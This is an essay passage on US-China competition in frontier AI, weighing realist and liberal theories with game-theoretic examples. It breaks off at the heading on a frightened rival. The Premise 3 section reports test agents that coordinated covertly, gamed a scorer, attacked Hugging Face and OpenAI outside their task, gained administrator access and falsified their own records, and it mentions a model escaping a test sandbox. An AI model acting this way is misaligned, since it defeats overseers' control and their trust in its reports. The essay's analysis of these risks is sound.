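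Offensive and defensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software can help either to repair them or to exploit them. Whether it favours attack depends on the target. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage against power grids and water plants, whose operators may leave known flaws unfixed for years. They think frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

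Charles Glaser, another defensive realist, argued in his 1990s article *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help* that a state that has to look after itself can do so by cooperating with rivals as well as by building more weapons. If it races, it may lose, and even if it keeps up, the security dilemma may leave it less safe. When those risks are greater than the risk that a rival will cheat on an agreement to limit weapons, a selfish state should prefer the agreement.

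Glaser (2012) calls it a grave mistake to judge a country's position by power alone, because oceans and nuclear weapons can protect it against a richer enemy. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and are separated by an ocean, so each can probably be more patient than Mearsheimer's theory allows.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser argues that a state should build up its arms if its circumstances really require it, even if this leads to war, and that a build-up is a mistake only when they do not. How this applies to AI depends on how dangerous the race is and how much the winner would gain.

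### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply defensive realism to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In November 2024 a congressional commission had urged the United States to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind such a race: that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should be alarmed by the race.

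One danger is war. If Chinese leaders thought an American project would soon leave them defenceless, they would have reason to attack it while they still could, using cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and chip plants. They might bet that the United States would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. The American government could escape this danger in three ways, none of them convincing:

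- Beijing might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing.
- The United States might hide the project, but the project's electricity use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- Beijing might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Another danger is that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they could not control it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive lead probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals would have time to match or obstruct a gradual improvement. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.

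They also worry that winning the race could harm the winner. The few people in charge of the AI system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over China, so a race meant to defend American democracy might end it. This risk should matter more to Washington than to Beijing, where power is already concentrated, though Chinese leaders might also fear whoever ran their project.

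Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They admit that a rational state might still accept a risk of human extinction. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build their system. Katzke and Futerman reply that the 20% is not fixed, because China would also prefer joint restraint if it could trust the United States.

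How much trust a state needs before holding back depends on the payoffs. In their example, Katzke and Futerman assign each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table appears to swap the other two payoffs, but to match their text, racing alone must be worth 2 and being left behind 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This threshold is very low because they assume that joint restraint is worth five times as much as winning.

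### A worked example

A less generous set of numbers, which are illustrative and not estimates, shows when their conclusion holds. Joint restraint is worth 3 to each side. If no catastrophe occurs, racing alone is worth 5, racing together is worth 2 to each side, and being left behind is worth 0. If either side races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, wiping out any gains and leaving both sides at −20.

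The expected value of racing alone is then 5 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p*, or 5 − 25*p*. Racing together is worth 2 − 22*p*, and being left behind is worth −20*p*, because the side that held back suffers the catastrophe too.

| *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of holding back is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 3.75 | 0.9 | −1 | never high enough |
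| 10% | 3 | 2.5 | −0.2 | −2 | at least 78% |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | −2.4 | −4 | at least 35% |

At 5%, each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (3.75 rather than 3) or races (0.9 rather than −1). Both therefore race and get 0.9 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side would race even if it completely trusted the other to hold back.

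At 10%, holding back is the better reply to restraint (3 against 2.5), but racing is still the better reply to racing (−0.2 against −2). This is an assurance game, so the choice depends on *q*, the probability that the rival will hold back:

- Holding back is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*).
- Racing is worth 2.5*q* − 0.2(1 − *q*).
- The two are equal when 0.5*q* = 1.8(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or about 78%.

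At 20%, the same steps give 3*q* = 1.6(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1.6 ÷ 4.6, or about 35%. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at *p* = 8%, where racing alone is worth exactly 3.

Katzke and Futerman write that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if the risk of disaster is "non-negligible". The example suggests that a non-negligible risk may not be enough, because a country still does better by racing when the chance of catastrophe is 5%.

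The value of winning makes the most difference. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes the race more frightening, but it also raises the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma until *p* passed 42.5%. Katzke and Futerman show convincingly that the assumptions behind the race imply great danger, but not that the danger grows faster than the value of winning.

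An offensive realist would object that 0 is too high a payoff for being at the mercy of a hostile power. Setting it at −10 raises the threshold at *p* = 10% from 78% to about 96%, and rivals are rarely that sure of each other.

The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, although competition may lead both to cut corners on safety. If the risk is 10% with one racer and 20% with two, holding back against a racing rival is worth −2 and racing is worth −2.4. Each side should then hold back no matter what the other does. But if the risk is 5% with one racer and 20% with two, each side wants to race alone and make the other back down. Jervis calls this game Chicken, which rewards threats and recklessness.

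Mutual restraint also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If Beijing puts *p* at 20% and Washington puts it at 5%, Washington will race. Beijing would have avoided a race, but expecting Washington to race, it will race as well, since its payoff is −2.4 if it races and −4 if it holds back alone.

Some writers think winning the AI race would bring less than the competitors suppose. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says in its subtitle that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a nuclear-armed rival safe to attack. An attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its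 systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, winning is worth less and losing is easier to bear, so restraint becomes more attractive. But leaders act on what they believe about a technology, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, so this helps only if they accept it.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose restraint that requires very little trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would ban and neither side could be sure that the other had stopped. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could see it by satellite and would not simply let it succeed.

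They expect each side to sabotage any project that seems close to giving the other dominance, or close to escaping control. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Spies would find out what a rival was building, and hackers or bribed insiders might then quietly spoil its training. If this failed, a government could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the centre itself. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection, since insiders and hackers could still sabotage it, and construction could take three to five times as long.

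Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, although governments would have to maintain it. They want each side to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. They compare a promise not to fortify data centres with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable.

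In the worked example, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If *p* = 5% and the rival has a one-in-four chance of disabling the project, which would leave the racer with 0, that value falls from 3.75 to about 2.8. That is low enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. However, the calculation leaves out the possibility that sabotage starts a war, the danger Katzke and Futerman put first. Hendrycks expects much the same attacks as they do, but he thinks the threat of them would keep the peace, while Katzke and Futerman think it is a reason never to begin the race.

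*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sides with the pessimists. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and this would be dangerously unstable. Attacks would also be hard to attribute because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for an attacker, but a government that cannot tell sabotage from a fault may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

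Nuclear deterrence also had a clearer threshold, since everyone would know if a bomb had gone off. AI has so far improved model by model, and it is hard to say which model would justify an attack. MAIM shows that structural realists can favour restraint without goodwill between the rivals, but it relies heavily on intelligence agencies to keep the peace.

### A different meaning of restraint

Defensive realism can also support building AI faster. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, recommends restraint in the military sense common in American foreign policy debates, with fewer overseas commitments and fewer wars. Lonergan and Jensen also want the United States to put more effort into its economy, including investment in computing power and cheap energy, and they favour looser regulation of AI companies.

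They begin from premises like Glaser's, that geography and nuclear weapons make the United States very secure and that a gap in AI therefore matters only if it is large enough to threaten the American homeland. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat and would rely less on trade restrictions against it.

Much of this would ease the rivalry, but it would not slow frontier AI. Lonergan and Jensen mention the fear that a race could end in catastrophe and note that some researchers doubt it, but they do not base their strategy on that fear. In the worked example, this amounts to setting *p* near zero, where building faster is always the better choice. Readers who put *p* higher can accept everything Lonergan and Jensen say about American security and still reject their advice on AI. The mutual restraint that Katzke and Futerman want requires a shared danger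 as well as a secure starting position.

### Kirshner's criticism and the structural reply

In *Addressing the China Challenge*, Jonathan Kirshner (2023) accepts that a state which already dominates its region is safer than one which does not, but thinks structural realists should also have asked how dangerous it is to seek dominance. Mearsheimer lists five modern powers, from Napoleonic France to the Soviet Union, that tried to dominate their regions and failed. Only the United States succeeded, and it had weak neighbours and was protected by two oceans. China is already very likely to survive, so a military bid for dominance would risk that survival for a small gain in safety. Kirshner argues that, by Mearsheimer's own assumptions, a rational state would not make such a bid.

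Likewise, having the only superintelligence might make a country very safe, but trying to get it could bring on sabotage or war. Mearsheimer has a partial defence. Kirshner's argument works best against conquest, and Mearsheimer thought China was more likely to grow rich and set limits for its neighbours than to try to conquer them. An AI programme looks more like economic growth than an invasion, at least until a rival becomes frightened enough to attack it.

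Kirshner also criticises Graham Allison of Harvard, who popularised the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Allison presents the war between Athens and Sparta as one that both sides tried hard to avoid. Kirshner replies that both chose it knowingly and that Pericles, the leading Athenian, argued for it. He thinks the real trap was the hubris that later led Athens to invade Sicily. In his view, great powers usually have several reasonable options, and their choices shape the conditions under which their rivals choose.

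One such choice is which theory to believe. Kirshner says that offensive realism is popular in Beijing, and RSIS's *John Mearsheimer in China* (2024) describes large audiences for Mearsheimer's lectures at leading Chinese universities. If officials in both capitals conclude from offensive realism that the other side must compete, each side will assign a low value to *q* and race, and the theory will have helped to produce the behaviour it predicts.

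Structural realists can reply that if great powers do have a choice, the outcome depends on who is choosing. Mearsheimer points out that nobody can know who will lead a country five years from now or what that person will think. Kirshner himself expects a rising China to become arrogant, and the United States to be first too arrogant and then too anxious to respond wisely. Mearsheimer also objected to a book by Glaser on the grounds that its theory is normative and does not explain what states actually do, and the same objection could be made to advice to be prudent.

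Even good judgement may not be enough. Jervis, who was much more hopeful about cooperation, thought that even wise leaders would have failed in Germany's position between France and Russia before 1914, because almost anything that made Germany safe would have alarmed its neighbours. On this view, an AI agreement that works only while prudent people govern both countries is too risky to rely on. An agreement would have to leave each side safe enough to survive a reckless government on the other.

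## How liberal theories explain the AI race

Structural realists assume that states all behave alike, whereas liberal theorists begin by asking what each state wants. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist whose work MIT's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025) summarises for students, accepts that power matters but thinks we first need to know how far two governments' aims conflict and how much each government cares about its aims. Liberals have argued that institutions help rivals to cooperate, that trade makes conflict more expensive, and that power is safer in the hands of democracies. Applied to AI, the arguments about institutions and trade mostly favour restraint, while the argument about democracy often supports racing.

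### Institutions and repeated dealings

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, the liberal institutionalists Keohane and Martin (1995) share Mearsheimer's assumptions that states are selfish and that nobody enforces their agreements. They expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common, and even then governments may fail to cooperate because each plans for the worst. An institution, such as a treaty body or a regular exchange of data, can reduce the need for such planning by giving governments information. It also makes promises more credible and helps each side reciprocate the other's restraint.

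For AI, the institution might be a shared register of large training runs. In the worked example above, a country facing a 10% risk of catastrophe had to be 78% sure its rival would show restraint. A register could raise the country's confidence to that level without changing the payoffs.

Repeated dealings can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, each country did better by racing, whatever its rival did. But suppose the two face the same choice repeatedly, and a country that races loses the other's restraint for good. A country that races alone gets 3.75 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 0.75, but 0.9 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2.1 each time. If *d* is the chance that another round will follow, the expected number of later rounds is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Restraint is the better choice when 2.1 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) is more than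 0.75, or when *d* is above about 26%.

Institutionalists expect cooperation to last when rivals will compete again, because a country that cheats in one round can be punished in the next. Ordinary AI competition easily meets this condition, since companies release new models every few months. But if one round could settle the whole contest, a country that cheated and won would have no later round to fear, and the institutionalist case would be much weaker.

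Keohane and Martin also answer Mearsheimer's argument that worries about who gains more will prevent an agreement. They reply that these worries matter most when there are only two major players and attack is easier than defence, and least when both sides stand to gain a lot. Frontier AI has two leading countries, which makes cooperation harder, but avoiding a catastrophe would be a very large gain for both.

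Mearsheimer objects more broadly that institutions merely reflect the balance of power, so that NATO, for example, did not itself keep the peace in Europe. Morgenthau similarly worried that an arms agreement would not last if it left the underlying political quarrel unresolved. An AI agreement that did not address Taiwan might not survive a crisis there. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions rest on power and interest, and claim only that having an institution makes a difference when power and interests are the same. They point out that Mearsheimer had expected NATO and the European Community to weaken after the Cold War, but both were expanding by 1995. This counts against Mearsheimer, but the members of those bodies were allies or partners, so it is weaker evidence of what an institution could do for rivals.

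### Chips, rare earths and the uses of dependence

The economic argument is that countries that trade heavily with each other have more to lose by fighting. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders despite both governments' efforts to separate them. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the example of Perplexity, an American AI company that lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot.

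Realists reply that a country which depends on its rival is vulnerable to it. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) writes that a country, or a group of close allies, can use this dependence as a weapon only if it has a near monopoly, buyers have no quick substitute, and cutting off supplies would hurt the buyer far more than the seller. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars and missiles. It earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. By one US government estimate that Fishman cites, losing 30% of the US supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

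Both governments have used these weapons. In April 2025 China answered President Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths. Within weeks Ford temporarily closed a car factory, and Washington agreed to scale back tariffs in return for relief from the restrictions. Later that year the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. China responded in October with controls on products containing "even traces" of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). After the two presidents met at a summit, each side suspended its new rule for a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. Washington also began to relax its limits on Nvidia's chips, Fishman adds, so China had used its control of rare earths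 to loosen American controls on chips.

The truce has barely held. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It still requires licences for seven rare earths under its April 2025 rules (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Later in November, China extended a separate pause on other mineral controls until 27 January, even after the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

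Realists are right that each government turned the other's dependence against it. But both then backed down because the damage was too great, which is roughly what liberals would predict. Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the two views. In a book that Snyder (2015) reviews in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Copeland argues that the effect of trade depends on whether governments expect it to continue and to benefit them. A truce that runs for two months at a time gives them little reason for confidence, and both are trying to become less dependent, which will take time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes to break China's hold on rare earths in two years, but a typical mining project takes nine to start producing.

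Washington also has to decide whether to use its leverage to deter China or to weaken it. Fishman points out that a government that wants to deter a rival should let the rival become dependent and keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve, while one that wants to weaken its rival should cut off supplies now. The same choice would arise under an AI agreement. The United States could threaten to stop selling chips if China broke the agreement, but only if China was still buying them.

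### The case for a democratic lead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an American lead in his essay "The Free World Must Prevail". He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology with which an American-led coalition beat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He particularly feared a dictator with such a lead. Past dictators needed soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order or join a revolt, but robots could replace those forces and make the dictator's rule permanent. Aschenbrenner admitted he did not know what China's leaders intended, but he thought the record of dictatorships was reason enough not to take the chance.

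He also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A two-year lead would let a country stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that it could control its systems, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He considered a treaty between close competitors fanciful because either side could win everything with a secret crash programme. He would offer China a deal only when American victory was certain. China would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on the technology's spread.

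Some of Aschenbrenner's argument has not held up. He expected that China might soon make enough chips to compete and could build power plants faster than the United States, but the United States still has far more compute. Its lead in models, however, is only about four to eight months on most recent estimates. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, that lead is too short to make the race safe.

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends that the United States and its allies extend their lead over China. Anthropic believes they may be able to "lock in" an advantage of 12 to 24 months. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, China cannot match a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic wants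 tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, action against smuggling and distillation, and more exports of American AI. It also asked the government to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, which the November rule partly does. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from these policies, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to assume it is wrong.

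Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. Repeated dealings work best in a continuing contest, so Anthropic has less reason than Aschenbrenner had to put off an agreement. But it thinks safety talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. It worries that close competition would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

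These are good reasons to worry about Chinese safety practices, but they do not show that a longer American lead would solve the problem. The leader would have to use some of its lead to work on safety, and Anthropic does not say how much. American companies would still be racing each other, however far behind China was. A plan to lock in American superiority would also worsen the security dilemma.

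In the worked example, fear of an autocratic victory has the same effect as the offensive realist's objection. It makes being left behind worse, so the United States would have to be almost certain of Chinese restraint before holding back. Mearsheimer would expect the United States to seek dominance regardless of who governed China, and liberals who fear an autocratic victory can end up recommending much the same policy.

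### Moral certainty and its critics

The strategists Elbridge Colby and Robert Kaplan want the United States to stop China from dominating Asia, but they share the classical realists' distrust of moral crusades. According to MIT's summary, they warn that ideology would turn each new development into a "test of which political system is superior".

Ding makes this criticism of Anthropic in ChinAI. A former evangelical Christian, he finds the company's paper dogmatic in its claims that a window of opportunity is closing and that the choice is between democratic and authoritarian AI. He notes that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the new paper predicts it by 2028. Ding also doubts that equally good models would let China pull ahead, because Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. In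 his research, he found that armies took decades to absorb electricity.

The comparison with electricity may not hold for cyberattacks, since software can spread much faster than generators and wiring. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security flaws in one month than they fixed in all of 2025. Ding is more persuasive when he says the paper offers too few possible futures. Neither of its scenarios includes an agreement between two countries with similar abilities to limit what they build.

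Hal Brands and Zack Cooper defend a role for ideology, arguing that concern about China's authoritarian government is justified and that appeals to principle help the United States win support at home and among its allies, as they did in the Cold War. Morgenthau could accept that a government's character affects how it will use power, as long as leaders still weighed the consequences of acting on that judgement.

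### Which promises can a rival believe?

A better liberal reply is that a country's type of government affects whether outsiders can check and believe its promises. A secret American AI project would have to stay hidden from journalists and opposition politicians, and unhappy employees could go to the press. A Chinese project would face fewer of these risks, so Washington would need other ways to detect it. It is also hard to tell how independent Chinese companies are of the state. Anthropic assumes that the Chinese government would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview. Ding partly agrees, since Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI developers, but he notes that it is unclear who must report under those rules.

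An open government can still be unreliable. Elections can remove the people who made a promise, and American chip policy changed direction several times between January 2025 and November 2026. China's leaders could probably tell if Washington broke an agreement, but they might doubt that the next president would keep it. American leaders might have the opposite problem, because the Chinese government stays in office for decades but is hard to observe. Chinese AI companies are in some ways more open than American ones, since anyone can test China's open-weight models while the best American models are closed. But a published model reveals little about what its developer has not released.

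### Where liberals and tragic realists part

Liberals and tragic realists can both support small agreements that require little trust. Xiao suggests that American and Chinese experts compare methods of safety testing, rehearse their responses to AI accidents, and find a way for their governments to communicate during one. Otherwise, a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack and have very little time to discover the error. Butterfield would have recognised the fear behind such a mistake but doubted that meetings of experts could remove it.

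Liberals tend to be more optimistic about what such steps can lead to. Moravcsik thinks trade and the spread of democracy have generally made states' aims less hostile over the past 75 years. A tragic realist expects the rivalry to last and would be satisfied with an agreement that prevented disaster for a time.

Liberals and tragic realists also disagree about how far to trust a powerful democracy. A liberal may see little danger in a two-year American lead, because voters and courts can restrain those who hold it. A tragic realist would want limits on the United States as well as China, because democracies can also overreach, as Athens did when its citizens voted to invade Sicily.

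## The tragic realist argument for mutual restraint, premise by premise

No single author states the whole tragic realist case for restraint in frontier AI. Put together from several writers, the argument runs:

1. Leaders cannot reliably foresee what a lead in frontier AI will bring them.
2. Powerful states tend to overrate their control of events.
3. Some of the dangers of frontier AI would strike the winner of a race as well as the loser.
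4. A rival's fear of being left behind is real, and may push it to act first.
5. Prudence therefore favours limits that both sides keep, while each retains the means to deter the other.

The argument is specifically for mutual restraint. Unilateral restraint, in which a country holds back regardless of what its rival does, has different risks and needs a separate justification.

### Kissinger and Allison's version

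*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) was the first prominent statement of the argument. Henry Kissinger had helped negotiate the first limits on nuclear missiles as President Nixon's national security adviser. He and Graham Allison began by admitting that nobody could say with confidence whether AI would undermine nuclear deterrence or let small groups make viruses that kill on a vast scale. But they thought governments knew enough to start making choices, which they could revise as they learned more.

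Kissinger and Allison dismissed the boldest proposals of that year, which included a six-month pause, the abolition of AI, and a global body to control it. These proposals reminded them of early nuclear plans that failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that a United Nations authority hold all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison claimed that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a competitor would use to threaten its survival. They made the more modest proposal that Presidents Biden and Xi meet privately and tell each other how they saw the risks and what they were doing about the worst ones. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them, and formal negotiations would come later.

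If their historical claim is right, rivals might agree on how to use AI and who else can have it, but are unlikely to agree on how capable it can become. The claim may be too strong, since the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which they praise, limited a technology that both superpowers wanted. They also thought AI was moving too fast for negotiations that take decades, and wanted limits in place before each country built AI into its security system. That is sensible, but the two countries would have to agree on limits before anyone knows what most needs limiting.

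### Premise 1: Leaders cannot foresee what a lead will bring

Nuclear history supports this premise well. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, yet Kissinger and Allison cite an intelligence estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. A large lead in warheads was worth much less than a large lead in battleships or tanks had once been.

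Forecasts of how long a lead in AI will last vary widely. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to Ferguson, the company expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's chief executive suggested 6 to 12 months, and that a Chinese firm had already found about 1,000 unknown software flaws using AI. A government with 18 months could plan to repair its most important networks first, but one with six months would barely have begun.

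The value of a longer lead is also unclear. Like Fearon, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt in *Demonstrating Restraint* that even the most advanced AI would make a nuclear-armed rival safe to attack.

One could reply that uncertainty is a reason to race. People insure their houses without knowing whether there will be a fire, and a country might spend money on a lead in AI for the same reason. Ferguson quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that it is "game over" if the United States does not win in AI. Even if Bessent is probably wrong, a modest chance that he is right could justify heavy spending.

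Racing reduces the risk of falling behind, but unlike home insurance, it may increase other risks by causing the rival to speed up and both sides to spend less time on testing. A country can insure itself without this drawback by improving the defences of its own networks, watching its rival closely, and keeping enough chips and skilled staff to resume development quickly. An agreement would also provide some insurance, because a rival that is also holding back is less likely to surprise the other side.

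These points give a country little reason to hold back alone against a rival it cannot observe. In that case the insurance argument is strong, and uncertainty counts against restraint. Premise 1 gives leaders a reason to distrust promises of victory, but they should be equally suspicious of assurances that losing would not matter.

### Premise 2: Powerful states overrate their control

Tragic realists usually illustrate this with Athens or Vietnam. Ferguson adds the American war against Iran in 2026. AI helped American forces choose targets, and the Pentagon reported striking more than 2,000 of them in four days. The United States killed Iran's supreme leader and wrecked much of the country's military. What remained of the regime then closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. When Ferguson wrote in June, American forces could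 not reopen the strait at an acceptable cost, and they had used up an alarming share of some munitions.

Ferguson suspects that newspapers exaggerated AI's part in the war. Still, the technology seems to have found targets quickly, roughly as its supporters promised. The trouble that followed had little to do with finding targets. A government could likewise judge correctly what a frontier AI system can do and still misjudge what its enemies will do next.

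One war proves little about states in general, and powerful states are not always reckless. Ferguson himself admires the self-restraint of the Truman administration, which had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to dictate terms to Moscow. Overconfidence is a tendency, so one still needs evidence that a particular government is overconfident. Ferguson finds that evidence in the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance", although a government can talk about dominance without believing it would be easy.

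Arms controllers can be overconfident too, which is a more awkward problem for tragic realists. Officials who negotiate an AI agreement may overrate their ability to catch cheating or to make their own companies comply. Premise 2, if true, applies to them too. The sensible response is to prefer simple agreements that fallible people can run and to avoid any agreement whose failure would be fatal.

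### Premise 3: Some dangers would strike the winner too

The best evidence for this premise comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 it was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve by mistake of their designers.

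Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and then reconstructed how AI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another through a service for installing software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some began assigning work to others. About 700 joined the attack.

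The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a trick for producing the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check their methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents did all of this without improving their scores. Some had recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.

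The agents then attacked OpenAI, which had built them, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI had these models before anyone else, but its lead in AI did not protect it from them.

OpenAI's handling of the episode also supports the warning about overconfidence. One of its teams had noticed messages between agents and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security alert on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI closed one loophole, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company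 at first understood the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to forbidden strategies to get through hard tasks.

Other dangers would threaten the winner as well as the loser. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information onto the internet. Ferguson reports that Bessent's greatest fear is that somebody will use AI and biological data to produce something ten times worse than Covid. An engineered virus would spread in the winning country too, though Bessent treats the danger as a reason for the United States to win.

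A sceptic can fairly point out that the July attack did limited harm. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. On this reading, the attack was a laboratory accident that engineers can learn from, and a country with a longer lead would have more time to learn. The investigation also had weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

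Engineers will no doubt learn from the attack, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. A leader may also not spend its extra time on safety. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). But OpenAI did delay some of its most advanced training runs, and it now says it will slow the growth of its models' abilities when safety requires it.

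That delay shows that some restraint needs no treaty. A company whose computers are at risk has a selfish reason to slow down, and so does a government that fears losing control of its systems. But one country's caution does nothing to prevent accidents in the other. The agents' attack spread from one company to another within days, and it could have crossed a border just as easily. Each country therefore has an interest in how carefully the other's developers test their models. Only an agreement, or at least a willingness to match each other's precautions, can serve that interest.

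Chinese officials accept, at least on paper, that the danger exists. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China identified loss of control as a core risk in new AI guidance, though the guidance is not law, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). A break-in with limited damage is also weak evidence about the odds of a catastrophe, and those odds strongly affected whether restraint was the better choice in the game between two racing countries.

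### Premise 4: A frightened rival may act first

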